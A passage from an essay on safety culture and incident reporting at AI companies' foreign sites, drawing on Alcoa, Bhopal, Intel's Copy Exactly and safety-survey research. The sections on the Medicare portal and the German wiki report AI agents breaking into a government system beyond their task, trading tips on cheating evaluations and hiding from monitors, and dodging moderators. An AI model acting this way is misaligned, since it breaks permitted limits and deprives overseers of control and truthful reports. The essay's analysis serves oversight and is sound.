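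O'Neill nevertheless sent two senior colleagues to investigate. They found that fumes had built up in a building some months earlier and that people had fallen ill. The executive in charge, Robert Barton, had put in ventilation, and the workers had recovered within a day or two. But Barton had not reported the illnesses to headquarters. O'Neill dismissed him, although he was one of the company's most senior managers.

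According to Duhigg, Barton had dealt with the danger at the plant, but other Alcoa plants could not learn from an incident they had never heard about. The Singapore example has the same gap, because blocking one website solves the problem for only one customer. The Alcoa case also shows that headquarters can put little trust in a site's clean record when the person responsible for the site supplies it. O'Neill learned the truth because outsiders could reach him separately, through the shareholders' meeting.

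Alcoa's managers probably learned from the dismissal that hiding an incident was more dangerous than having one, but they could also have learned to hide incidents better. Which lesson people draw may depend on whether they have seen colleagues report promptly and keep their jobs, and a single case can't settle that. The comparison with AI is also limited, because factory fumes are easier to recognise than a misbehaving model. But the manager's behaviour needed no bad intentions, so a manager at an AI developer could well act the same way.

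### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and OpenAI did not tell the government until September. There is no sign that a foreign subsidiary was involved, so the case concerns how a company warns another country rather than a foreign office's failure to report.

*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's explanation of the incident. The company was training and testing an experimental model for internal use, without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. When the model had trouble getting the figures, it found a way into a statistics service run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and ran commands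 there. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen anyone's medical records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the warning almost hour by hour, using emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
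| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| Nine days after the email | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials have been told | 92 |

No one at OpenAI wrote the incident down until nearly two-thirds of the 83 days before the email had passed. The company found it only by reviewing billions of old training and evaluation runs after its models attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. Better reporting by staff would not have helped much in those first weeks, because no one on staff knew about the incident.

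The other 29 days are harder to excuse. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). He said the company had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information". The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

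Four weeks of checking did not produce an accurate warning for Services Australia. The email of 10 September told the agency there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. OpenAI's statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in between. If so, the checking had still missed a fact the agency badly needed. There is a case for waiting, because a hasty warning can send a security team looking for something that never happened, and OpenAI has now notified more than 100 organisations about incidents of this kind. But if the checking did miss that fact, an early, incomplete warning followed by corrections would have served the agency better.

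OpenAI also sent the warning to the wrong place. Its email, which described a "security vulnerability", went to an address that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public. It arrived at 2:42 a.m. on a Thursday in eastern Australia, which was 9:42 a.m. on Wednesday in San Francisco. The agency added to the delay. Nobody there saw the email for almost 36 hours, until a daily check of the inbox on Friday afternoon, just before the weekend, and Services Australia then took several more days to tell the rest of the government.

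A foreign office could help with this last step. Its staff are more likely to know which official to ring, and they work similar hours. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and offered to work with Australia on how developers and governments should disclose such incidents. A list of named contacts in each country, with someone responsible for keeping it current, would be an easy start.

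### When headquarters is where the report stops

An incident on a German-language website suggests that a report may not be safe even after it reaches the right people at headquarters, contrary to the assumption in the Singapore example.

For about two months in 2026, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant site about programming, as a private message board. In more than 15,000 edits, they exchanged tips on cheating in evaluations and hiding from human monitors. Independent researchers pieced this together, as *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports. The site's moderators noticed and began deleting pages in June, and one agent responded by posting a workaround for the others on a backup page. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI web addresses came to the site, which the researchers took as a sign that OpenAI staff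 had found out and shut the agents down.

If that is right, the information reached somebody inside the company who stopped the agents, but it went no further. OpenAI confirmed the incident publicly only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees said that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which is narrower than what the employees alleged. It has not said when it learned of the incident.

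Two members of the US Congress had already asked OpenAI whether it knew of cases similar to the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki, but did not confirm when. Most of this difference is probably because European law requires such reports in serious cases, which American law did not.

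At a company with several sites, an employee in Dublin could learn from a European regulator about an incident that colleagues in San Francisco were keeping quiet about, or vice versa. Staff abroad also need to receive reports as well as send them, because an agent that cheats in one office's evaluations may be cheating in another's.

### The channels AI companies describe

Nine days after Nolan's article, OpenAI announced a procedure that lets any employee flag a suspected case of misalignment for the safety and alignment teams to review. Requiring only a suspicion is a good choice, because the engineer in Singapore doesn't have to decide what counts as an incident.

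According to Fried and Sabin, reviewers put each case on one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, which usually involve other organisations, take longer. If the reviewers decide against disclosing a case, an employee who disagrees can take it to senior leadership.

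The Medicare breach would presumably have gone on the slow track, since it involved another organisation. OpenAI can issue a first notice before it finishes investigating, but security and legal obligations can delay the details. The right to appeal helps if a reviewer has misjudged a case, but not if senior leaders want it kept quiet, as the employees in the wiki case alleged. In the earlier arithmetic, an appeal would be a direct channel that shares its last hand-off with the ordinary chain.

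Whistleblowing policies protect people who report wrongdoing, including wrongdoing by their own managers. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to early June, scored nine developers on protection for staff who report breaches of a company's safety framework or public safety commitments. Four scored 10 and five scored 0. Some developers told the institute that staff could report anonymously, or go to a board member or an independent third party. One promised to acknowledge a report within seven days and give an update within thirty. That is reasonable for a complaint about a manager but far too slow when an agent is inside somebody else's computer, so a site needs both a whistleblowing channel and a faster one for urgent incidents.

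It is less clear who would receive a report and be free to act on it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' published frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven scored zero for involving internal auditors. Only Anthropic's described in detail anything like an executive whose job is managing risk. The scores measure only what companies have published, and some may do more.

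Almost none of this deals specifically with foreign staff. OpenAI's phrase "any employee" presumably includes people employed by its British or Irish subsidiary, but the company could easily say so explicitly. The institute asked developers whether they protect current employees, former employees, contractors, research partners, suppliers and people who help a whistleblower, but it didn't distinguish the parent's employees from a subsidiary's. A promise not to retaliate may also mean different things under different countries' employment laws.

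People in a foreign office will judge the promise partly by what happens to colleagues nearby. The index mentions a DeepMind engineer who claimed in a British employment tribunal that Google had dismissed him unfairly after he protested against its military work for Israel. Google disputes his account. His case concerns a protest, not an incident report, but it may still worry someone in the London office who is deciding whether to report a problem.

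The institute suggests surveying staff anonymously, with a target of at least 70% agreeing that they can raise safety concerns without fear. A company with foreign sites should look at the results for each site separately. If 80% of 900 people at headquarters agree but only 40% of 100 people abroad do, the company passes with 76% overall.

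## What shapes safety culture at a foreign site

Suppose a company surveys its offices and finds that staff in Singapore feel much less free to raise safety concerns than staff in San Francisco. The cause could be local management, if the head of the Singapore office gets irritated whenever someone delays a project. It could also be a lack of money and attention from the parent company, if engineers reported a broken test tool last year and headquarters never paid to replace it. Managers at headquarters may instead blame national culture, the values and habits that people in a country tend to share.

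Any of these would lower the survey score, so the score alone isn't enough to identify the cause. They need different remedies, but they can overlap. For example, the head of the office may be irritable because headquarters rewards only speed.

### How surveys measure safety culture

A safety culture survey asks staff how strongly they agree with statements about their workplace. *Safety sans Frontières* (Reader, Noort and colleagues, 2015) used 19 such statements to study air traffic organisations in 17 European countries. The statements covered managers' and colleagues' commitment to safety, cooperation, incident reporting, communication and support. For example, staff rated whether they got timely feedback on the safety issues they raised. On average 61% of staff replied, ranging from 22% in one country to 98% in another. A survey with a 22% response rate may miss the staff who have the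 most to fear from replying.

Managers and operational staff, such as air traffic controllers, often described the same organisation differently. The table gives their average scores for managers' commitment to safety, on a five-point scale where higher is better.

| Region of Europe | Operational staff | Managers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | 4.24 | 4.44 | 0.20 |
| Eastern | 3.71 | 4.03 | 0.32 |
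| Western | 3.47 | 3.90 | 0.43 |
| Southern | 2.50 | 4.03 | 1.53 |

*Safety culture and power* (Tear, Reader and colleagues, 2020), a study of 13,573 air traffic staff, found that the gap in scores between managers and other staff was wider where power distance, the acceptance of hierarchy, was large. Managers in Eastern and Southern Europe gave identical average scores, so a survey of managers alone would have missed the largest problem in the table.

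People in different countries may also answer the same question differently. Reader and colleagues found that the statements fitted together in much the same way across regions. But their statistical model fitted much worse when they assumed that people with the same underlying attitude would give the same average answer to each statement. The researchers took this as a sign of possible real differences among operational staff. It could also mean that some statements sound harsher in one language than another, in which case part of the gap between regions would reflect wording rather than attitudes.

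Reader and colleagues collected no data on accidents, and they cautioned that a low score does not necessarily mean air traffic control is unsafe. They also kept the countries anonymous, partly because public pressure to raise a score can lead an organisation to encourage positive answers. The Future of Life Institute's 70% target for staff who feel free to raise concerns could also lead managers to encourage positive answers if a company tied their pay to it.

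### How much national culture explains

Most of this research uses national scores developed by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. One score, uncertainty avoidance, measures how uncomfortable people tend to be with unfamiliar or ambiguous situations. *The relationship between national culture and safety culture* (Noort, Reader and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey of 13,616 air traffic employees in 21 European countries. Safety culture scores were lower in countries with higher uncertainty avoidance. The paper suggests that people there may be more anxious about risk, rely more on set procedures and worry more about reporting incidents.

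In the earlier survey of 17 countries, correlations between uncertainty avoidance and the six parts of safety culture ranged from −0.27 to −0.40, and the strongest was with incident reporting. Squaring these correlations shows that uncertainty avoidance accounts for about 7% to 16% of the variation in individual scores, compared with about 3% to 8% for power distance.

These percentages describe differences between people, and national culture could explain a larger share of the difference between countries' averages. But the air traffic data can't show whether it does, because each country has its own air traffic organisation, so the employer, its managers and the national regulator change along with the national culture. Reader and colleagues recommended studying a single organisation that operates globally but is managed from one country.

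In *The role of national culture in determining safety performance*, Mearns and Yule (2009) studied the workforce of a multinational engineering company in six countries, as part of research on the oil and gas industry. Risk-taking and accident rates depended more on how committed workers thought management was to safety, and how well they thought safety measures worked, than on national values. This is probably the most useful result for an AI company, although "management" could mean a local supervisor or the parent's executives. National culture may also affect how workers judge their managers, in which case the result for management includes some of the effect of national culture.

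The same management behaviour can also have different effects in different places. *Confirmatory Cross-Cultural Research* (Janssens, Brett and Smith, 1995) compared workers' views at American, French and Argentine plants in one division of an American multinational, all with the same corporate safety policy. Management's general concern for employees affected the priority given to safety less in France than in the US, and more in Argentina. An emphasis on production had less effect on how safe Argentine workers thought their plant was. The researchers had predicted differences from the countries' cultural profiles, which makes the result more persuasive than an explanation invented afterwards. With only three countries, though, some other difference between the plants could have produced the same pattern.

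If the finding holds more widely, a company could misjudge what its foreign staff need. An executive who makes a point of caring about employees may see good results in one office and assume the same approach will work in another. If it doesn't, the executive may conclude that staff there care less about safety.

Comparing employers within one country removes most of the effect of national culture. *Assessment of workplace safety climate among power sector employees* compared multinational and local companies in Pakistan. The multinationals' overall scores met the questionnaire's threshold and were fairly even across topics. At local companies, staff rated management more highly than they rated their fellow workers. The researchers thought that staff were afraid to criticise management, even in an anonymous survey. The comparison isn't perfect, because multinationals may attract different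 people, but it suggests that employers in the same country can differ a good deal in how openly their staff answer.

Large differences can also appear between culturally close countries. Reader and colleagues cite a joint construction project on which Danish workers had four times as many lost-time injuries per worker as Swedish workers. Differences in safety law, job stability, training and attitudes explained part of the gap.

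The evidence therefore supports a modest role for national culture, probably strongest in people's willingness to report mistakes, but not the claim that it explains most of the difference between one company's sites. The study of withheld opinions inside one multinational supports the same conclusion.

Noort and colleagues propose adjusting each organisation's score for its country's uncertainty avoidance. Otherwise, they argue, organisations in some countries will always rank low and nobody will notice what they do well. This is useful for finding good practice, but using it to decide whether a site is safe enough would be a mistake. If staff in a country are afraid to report incidents, the adjustment removes part of that problem from the score while the incidents still go unreported.

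### Country averages and individual people

Even a real difference between countries is weak evidence about a particular employee. In the air traffic survey, operational staff in Northern Europe averaged 4.08 for incident reporting (standard deviation 0.69), compared with 3.23 (standard deviation 0.84) in Western Europe. Despite this large gap, if the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen employee from Western Europe would give a higher score than a randomly chosen one from Northern Europe about 22% of the time.

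Hofstede's scores are averages too. OSHwiki, an online encyclopaedia run by the European Union's workplace safety agency, warns that they do not apply to everyone in a country. The problem is worse for a research office that recruits internationally, because a score for Britain describes the general population there, and many of the office's staff may have grown up elsewhere. A manager who expects an engineer from a high power-distance country to keep quiet may stop asking for the engineer's opinion, leaving the engineer fewer chances to speak up.

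### Bhopal

The chemical plant at Bhopal, in central India, is an extreme case of safety declining at a foreign subsidiary. On the night of 2 December 1984, the plant released about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate (MIC), a highly toxic chemical used to make pesticides. According to *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005), an estimated 3,800 people died immediately, and 15,000 to 20,000 more reportedly died early over the next two decades.

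Union Carbide India Limited owned the Bhopal plant. Its American parent, Union Carbide Corporation, held 50.9% of the shares (CounterPunch, *The Crime of Union Carbide*, 2010). India's government had insisted on substantial local investment and held 22% itself. The process came from the parent, and *Rethinking Bhopal*, published by the Bhopal Medical Appeal, a group that campaigns for survivors, says the builders worked from blueprints of Union Carbide's methyl isocyanate (MIC) unit in Institute, West Virginia.

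Union Carbide's subsidiary at Bhopal began with fairly demanding standards. *Bhopal* (Ayres and Rohatgi, 1987) reports that the first operating technicians had the equivalent of at least two years of college in chemistry or chemical engineering, followed by six months of training from Union Carbide. The parent's operating manual required managers to keep methyl isocyanate (MIC) cold, store it in stainless steel, and have valves and pipes inspected regularly. When the plant began to lose money, managers cut staffing and lowered educational requirements.

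One warning came in December 1981, when a leak of phosgene, another toxic gas, killed an operator. In May 1982 three engineers from the American parent came to check whether the plant met the parent's standards, according to ICMR's *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy* (2002). The visit led to no lasting improvement. The National Academies' *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) lists the root causes that several investigations identified, including staff cuts, high turnover, poor maintenance and a failure to respond to safety concerns raised in inspections.

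By 1984 falling demand had left the plant running well below capacity. In July local managers were told to close it and prepare it for sale. When no buyer appeared, the subsidiary planned to dismantle key units and ship them to another developing country. The plant kept operating meanwhile, with safety equipment and procedures that Broughton describes as far below those at the Institute plant.

The local managers' attitude made safety worse. *The Crime of Union Carbide*, by the campaign group Bhopal Medical Appeal, reports that management told a union leader who had complained about safety "to refrain from making vague and general complaints which have no basis". The refrigeration for the methyl isocyanate (MIC) tanks was already off by then.

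Ayres and Rohatgi describe the condition of the main safeguards on the night of the leak:

| Safeguard | Purpose | Condition that night |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keep MIC near 0°C and always below 15°C | Off for several months; tanks at about 20°C |
| Scrubber | Neutralise up to about 8 tonnes of escaping MIC an hour | Down for maintenance |
| Flare tower | Burn escaping gas | Disconnected, with a section of pipe missing |
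| Spare tank | Take MIC from a tank in trouble | Almost empty, but the gauge showed it about 20% full, and staff did not use it |
| Metal sheet in the pipe | Keep water out of the tank during pipe washing | Nobody had inserted it |

Workers began washing pipes at about 10:30 p.m., and water apparently leaked into a tank of MIC, which gives off great heat when it reacts with water. At 11 p.m. the tank's pressure gauge showed 10 pounds per square inch, compared with the recommended 2 to 3. The supervisor and the control room operator apparently assumed the instruments were faulty, a reasonable guess in a plant where many gauges did not work. At 11:45 a worker reported a leak, and the supervisor decided to deal with it after the next tea break. An hour later the tank was rumbling and gas was escaping.

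In March 1985, Union Carbide offered another explanation for the water, suggesting that someone might have let it in deliberately. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Firm Calls ‘Deliberate’ Act Possible in Bhopal Disaster*, a company vice president thought an accidental connection unlikely because the fittings for different pipes had different labels, colours and sizes. The chairman, Warren Anderson, declined to "impute malice". The company later blamed disgruntled employees or Sikh extremists, and two decades after the leak its website still attributed the disaster to sabotage.

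Broughton, who is strongly critical of the company, calls these sabotage scenarios fabricated and says that numerous independent sources disputed them. Ayres and Rohatgi also describe how water could have entered the tank without sabotage, through a defective valve and two others that staff had wrongly left open. Even if someone added the water on purpose, that would not explain why refrigeration had been off for months or why a piece of the flare's pipe was missing.

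Union Carbide also argued that its Indian subsidiary had built and run the plant by itself. Local managers did run it day to day, and local officials knew of safety problems but were reluctant to put a heavy burden on a large employer. But the parent company owned most of the shares, had supplied the technology and the manual, and had sent its own engineers to inspect the site. It may not have ordered each cut, but it could have found out whether the refrigeration was running.

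National culture is a poor explanation for the decline. India's culture can't have changed much between 1977 and 1984, but the plant's income, staffing, training and maintenance changed a great deal. Weak regulation probably made the decline easier, but that reflects India's institutions rather than its workers' beliefs about risk.

The American plant also had hazards. According to *Rethinking Bhopal*, Union Carbide's managers received a safety survey of the MIC unit at Institute in September 1984, which described how leaking cooling water could start a runaway reaction in a storage tank. So the parent company had a written warning about this kind of accident less than three months before the leak in India.

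*The export of hazardous industries in 2015* reports that the public reaction to Bhopal led large chemical companies to announce that they had no double standards between countries. Companies can keep this promise more easily when they open a new plant than when an old plant is losing money.

An evaluation team whose work the company plans to move elsewhere is a more realistic parallel to the Bhopal pesticide plant, which was awaiting a buyer, than an AI research hub in London is. Experienced testers leave the team, nobody pays to repair its tools, and those who remain get used to strange results. When a new model then produces a strange result because of a serious problem, they may blame the tools, as the operators at Bhopal blamed the gauge.

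### What a company can do if it can't install a culture

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that a safety culture grows out of an organisation's history, power relations and everyday work. In this view, culture affects which actions people see as possible and legitimate, but it does not perform those actions. The paper draws on the sociologist Susan Silbey, who criticised engineers for treating culture like an operating system that they can install. A company would be treating culture this way if it responded to a poor survey result by sending the foreign office a training course and a set of values. The National Academies' *Strengthening the Safety Culture of the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry* similarly describes culture as something an organisation is, which makes it hard to change deliberately.

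Kroll and colleagues give the example of an official critic, someone a company assigns to argue against each launch. Experiments have found that assigned dissent has limited effects when it isn't sincere or colleagues treat it as a formality. The critic also needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision, and a foreign office can easily have a critic with none of these.

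Kroll and colleagues still accept that some team training improves safety considerably, especially when it helps people overcome barriers of rank. They also recommend investigating failures without looking mainly for someone to blame, rehearsing emergencies, and asking teams to imagine that a project has already failed and explain why. They warn that these practices work only if the organisation acts on what people find.

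The most practical suggestion is to decide in advance which concerns will stop work. Many technology companies already do this to keep their services running. For example, a company that promises a service will be available 99.9% of the time allows for about 43 minutes of failure over 30 days, known as an error budget. If the service uses up the budget, the company delays new features until the service is reliable again. Senior managers can often override the rule, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review afterwards.

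An AI company could agree before training begins that any unexplained drop in a dangerous-capability score will delay release until someone outside the project has explained it. A tester in London would then only have to show that the score had dropped, not persuade executives in California that the drop justified a delay. The tester's courage, rank and nationality would matter less. Headquarters would need to keep to the rule the first time a delay hurt the business, because staff at other sites would notice whether it did.

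An error budget works partly because an unreliable service loses customers, which gives the company its own reason to keep to the budget. Kroll and colleagues think that where safety conflicts with both the short-term and long-term interests of a company, the pressure has to come from outside, for instance from regulation. Much of a frontier safety framework may conflict with a company's interests in this way.

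Their evidence comes mainly from disasters, so it is hard to know how many organisations had the same faults without an accident. They also reject the focus on risks from hypothetical future AI, which are a large part of what frontier safety frameworks are meant to address. But their argument about how organisations work does not depend on that view, and it fits Bhopal well. The subsidiary had a manual and an inspection, but by 1984 it no longer provided the staff and maintenance needed to make them useful.

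### Researchers who can leave

These studies mostly cover people in stable jobs, such as air traffic controllers and plant workers. Many AI researchers are highly paid and can move to another company or country fairly easily. Nobody seems to have measured what shapes their attitudes to safety, so this part of the comparison is speculative.

National culture probably has less influence on a research team at a foreign site than local law does. The team may include people from ten countries who studied at similar universities and have worked for the same few employers, so they are likely to share professional habits that aren't typical of the country where they work. Under local immigration law, though, a researcher whose visa depends on the job has more to lose from a quarrel with a manager than a colleague who is a citizen, even if they earn the same.

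Local management should still matter a great deal. Even highly paid researchers have reason to avoid annoying the person who assigns their projects and decides on their promotion. The parent company's money and attention matter too, since even conscientious researchers can't repeat a test without computing time. Pay in shares, as at OpenAI's British subsidiary, may also give researchers a personal interest in an early release.

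Kroll and colleagues note that leading AI developers can choose among employers and do change jobs because a company seems serious or unserious about safety. This gives them some power over the company, but it also means they can leave instead of speaking up. When people leave every year, the site loses what they knew about its weak points. High turnover was one of the problems at Bhopal, where a new operator would not have known which gauges to trust.

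Departures can also raise a survey score. Suppose an office has 100 researchers, of whom 60 feel free to raise safety concerns and 40 do not. If 25 of the 40 leave for other companies, 60 of the remaining 75 feel free to speak. The score has risen from 60% to 80%, and the office now passes the 70% target although nothing about it has improved. The company would learn this only by asking the 25 why they left.

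## Measures that carried practices intact to foreign sites

Several companies have kept a demanding practice working at many sites for years. Intel copied whole factories, an aerospace group decided in advance what its subsidiaries could change, and Microsoft moved experienced people to India and gave its sites the same managers and tools. Each measure has drawbacks and suits some safety practices better than others.

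### Copying details nobody understands

Intel once had six factories that nominally ran the same process, but each plant manager chose the equipment and recipes, so moving a product from one plant to another was almost impossible. In Stanford eCorner's *Copy Exactly* (2009), Craig Barrett, who ran Intel's manufacturing at the time, recalls telling 21 senior managers that every factory would now look the same and run the same recipe. When one asked whether they would get to vote on it, Barrett said they would, but that he had 22 votes, enough to overrule them all.

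Under the resulting method, called Copy Exactly, a new factory reproduces everything in the development factory that might affect the process, even if no one knows why it matters. Engineers even tried to match the colour of workers' gloves and the type of fluorescent light, according to China Daily (2006). One new factory had a door that led nowhere, because the door it copied had led to another building.

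In INSEAD Knowledge's *Knowledge transfer*, the strategy professor Gabriel Szulanski thinks copying practices exactly makes sense because companies often don't know why their own practices work. Exact copying also makes faults easier to trace. A German chemical company copied its processes to the letter at a new plant in Thailand, ran into unexpected problems, and soon traced them to a difference in the water. If it had also made ten changes of its own, it would have had eleven possible causes to check.

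An AI company could do something similar with a dangerous-capability test. Before a foreign site tested anything new, its staff could repeat headquarters' test, with the same tools and settings, on a model that headquarters had already tested. If the model solved 80 of 200 tasks in San Francisco but only 50 in London, one of the setups would probably have a fault, though a gap of a few tasks could be chance. Staff would have few possible causes to check because nobody had changed anything on purpose.

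There is some evidence that a working example helps. *Template Use and the Effectiveness of Knowledge Transfer* (Jensen and Szulanski, 2007) followed Rank Xerox for eight years as it tried to spread practices across 15 western European countries in three successive efforts. The first and third succeeded, but the second failed. Szulanski told INSEAD Knowledge that it failed mainly because staff had no working example to copy, although top management had backed all three equally. One failure is weak evidence, since something else may have changed in those years.

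In *Stickiness and the Adaptation of Organizational Practices*, the same researchers analysed 122 transfers of good practice inside companies and found that adapting a practice made it harder to move across borders, the opposite of what they had expected. The causation could partly run the other way, because people are more likely to adapt a practice that is already giving them trouble. BYU News describes a similar finding from the Mail Boxes Etc. franchise in 23 countries, where licensees who changed the business plan too early did worse. But franchisees run their own businesses, so they are a weaker guide to what an owned subsidiary would do.

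### How Intel approves a change

Under Copy Exactly, engineers can still propose improvements after a transfer, but an approved change has to go into every factory. *Evaluation of Continuous Batch Processing for Vertical Diffusion Furnaces* (Fong, 1998) describes how an engineer set out a proposal in a standard document called a white paper, which three groups reviewed. These groups handled more than 75 white papers a week.

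| Group | Members | What it examined |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Engineering Team | At least one engineer from each site, all in the same speciality | Technical merit, problems at particular sites, level of risk |
| Integration Joint Engineering Team | Reliability and integration specialists from several sites | What data the proposal needed, and whether the data were good enough |
| Process Change Control Board | Reviewers for the whole network | Risk, the plan for testing and introducing the change, completeness of the record |

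Fong followed one proposal through all three. Intel wanted its furnaces to hold a second batch of silicon wafers ready while the first was still inside. The engineers had to decide whether the second batch could go in before anyone had measured the first. This would save time, but if the furnace had drifted out of adjustment, Intel would lose two batches instead of one.

Engineers at the development factory preferred not to wait, because they had worked that way before. The other factories thought the risk was too high, and one of them had little to gain from the extra speed. The joint team chose to wait. Having developed the process did not give the development factory the final say, which is a useful precedent for a company whose foreign office disagrees with headquarters.

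The joint team then tried to put the proposal in the lowest review class, which would have saved a week. A member of the control board objected because the wafers would now queue in a rack inside the furnace, and he wanted evidence that they would not collect more dust there. Intel had used these racks for two generations of its process, but nobody could find any data. The engineers ran a test, and the proposal passed. Another engineer asked whether heat from the furnace might make oxide grow on the waiting wafers, so they ran a second test with 25 wafers and found no growth.

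An AI company could copy this arrangement fairly directly. People from every site would see a proposed change to a safety test, and someone outside the project would check whether the proposers had understated the risk. But the standard of proof in the dust test was weak. The wafers in the rack collected more particles than the others, and the proposal passed because the difference was not statistically significant. A harmful change is more likely to pass that standard in a small test than in a large one. If a change raised a safeguard's failure rate from 2% to 6%, 50 trials of each version would produce about one failure with the old version and three with the new, a difference that could easily be chance. With 1,000 trials of each, the expected 20 and 60 failures would leave little doubt that the new version was worse. It would be better to require the proposer to show that the new version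 is not worse by more than an agreed margin.

Intel also had no online way to search old white papers, and Fong thought the archive might have contained an earlier dust test.

Once Intel had approved the change, it built the rule into the equipment. The furnace's controller held each batch until the measurements on the previous one were complete, so technicians did not have to remember to wait. Technicians on all four shifts still received training.

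### When a freeze pays

Terwiesch and Xu (2004), in *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy*, built a mathematical model of when a company should stop changing a new process for a while. They separate how good the recipe is from how well people know how to follow it. A better recipe can raise future performance, but it also makes some of what people have learned obsolete. In simplified form, knowledge changes over time as follows:

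change in knowledge = (a × learning effort) − (b × process change)

Here *a* measures how quickly effort turns into knowledge, and *b* measures how much knowledge each change destroys. For example, an evaluation team might gain 10 points of skill a month by practising a test and lose 15 points whenever headquarters revises it. If headquarters revises the test every three months, the team gains a net 15 points a quarter. If it revises the test every month, the team loses a net 5 points a month despite practising.

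Terwiesch and Xu found that delaying changes can be best even when making them costs nothing. Delay helps most when people initially understand the process poorly, learning is difficult, the product has a short life and demand for it grows quickly. Many of these conditions seem to apply to AI development, so its fast pace alone is not a reason to reject the method.

But Intel applied Copy Exactly only after a process had left the laboratory and a factory was trying to produce large volumes with it. While Intel was still inventing a process, its engineers needed the freedom to try things. A research team in London is often doing that kind of work, and may have no finished process to copy.

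The model also measures success by profit. A factory that keeps an old recipe for six more months gives up some savings, but a safety test left unchanged for six months may miss a new danger. A sensible compromise would be to freeze a test while a company evaluates one AI model and revise it before the next, with an urgent process for fixing serious flaws.

Copying has other drawbacks. Intel had to buy the same equipment its development factory had used, even when better machines were available. A marketing director at an equipment supplier complained that Intel used "some of the oldest equipment in the business", though suppliers prefer to sell new machines. Terwiesch and Xu, whose work the Intel Foundation partly funded, report that most competitors knew about the method and chose to change their processes faster. Barrett admitted to a Stanford eCorner audience that copying exasperated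 many Intel employees, who wanted to tune their own plants. AI researchers would probably dislike it at least as much.

### Permission to vary

An aerospace group took nearly the opposite approach. In *How are practices made to vary?*, Ansari, Reinecke and Spaan (2014) studied Hamilton Sundstrand, an American maker of aircraft systems with 18,000 employees and more than 150 sites worldwide. Its parent, United Technologies, wanted all its businesses to use Achieving Competitive Excellence, a quality management system of 12 tools. One manager said that if a system written for everyone is too specific, staff come to see it as bureaucratic "and it subsequently dies".

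The company certified sites at progressive levels of achievement, so staff at a new site could admit it was at an early stage and had less reason to pretend it had adopted everything. An AI company could tie each level to permission for certain work. At the lowest level, a site might run dangerous-capability tests only alongside experienced testers from elsewhere. Later it might run them alone, and eventually run its own review gate. The main office should have to earn its level too. The risk is that managers start working towards the certificate and lose interest in the practice.

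Hamilton Sundstrand also distinguished mandatory parts of the system from parts that a site could adapt. Ansari and colleagues use two measures that help make this distinction: fidelity, which is how closely a site's version resembles the original, and extensiveness, which is how fully the site carries it out. A London team that discusses test failures in writing, when San Francisco does so in a meeting, has changed the form of the practice but may still carry it out fully. If the rule requires reading 40 failed attempts and a team reads only 10, it has done a quarter of the work, even though the form is the same. Headquarters can usually allow a site to change the form of a practice, but not to do less of it.

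Finally, the company treated a practice that fit poorly at one site differently from one that fit poorly throughout the system. A country whose employment law conflicts with a reporting form needs its own version, but if engineers in five countries find the form confusing, the form itself is at fault and headquarters should rewrite it. Without this distinction, each site may quietly fix the same fault without headquarters learning of it.

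Ansari and colleagues relied on company documents and 12 interviews. They chose interviewees partly for their involvement with the system, so these people may have viewed it more favorably than most. The study explains how a practice can spread while varying, but it doesn't test whether sites would have done better by copying the practice exactly.

The Xerox and aerospace findings can be reconciled. Szulanski also expects companies to adapt a practice eventually, once the copy works. Copying is most useful where small technical details interact in ways nobody fully understands, as in a chip factory or the software that runs a capability test. Where a practice depends mainly on people being willing to use it, such as raising a doubt about a colleague's result, some freedom to adapt its form probably does more good than harm.

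### People who have seen it done well

Medical Xpress reported that John Gray, who studies drug plants, thought the best way to raise standards at a plant abroad might be to rotate in managers and line employees from plants with well-established quality programmes. Gray's study did not test this advice, but including line employees is sensible. A visiting director can explain why failed runs matter, but a tester who has read thousands of them can sit with a colleague and point out the one that looks wrong.

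Microsoft did something like this for Windows Vista. Early in the project, some engineers and executives moved from its Redmond headquarters to its site in Hyderabad, India. Bird and colleagues report that many had spent at least ten years at the company and most were originally from India. They were a small share of the Hyderabad staff, but they knew how Microsoft developed software and already had the trust of engineers in Redmond. They could vouch for new colleagues and tell them whom to contact in Redmond, which helped with one of the problems that had slowed engineers at Lucent.

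Intel moved people in the other direction. According to China Daily, employees from around the world spent more than a year at a development laboratory in Oregon, where each learned a small part of a new process to take home. For an office of 30 researchers, sending two away for a year would take up nearly 7% of its staff time. But unlike visiting experts, who eventually go home, the people who learn the practice this way stay at the foreign site.

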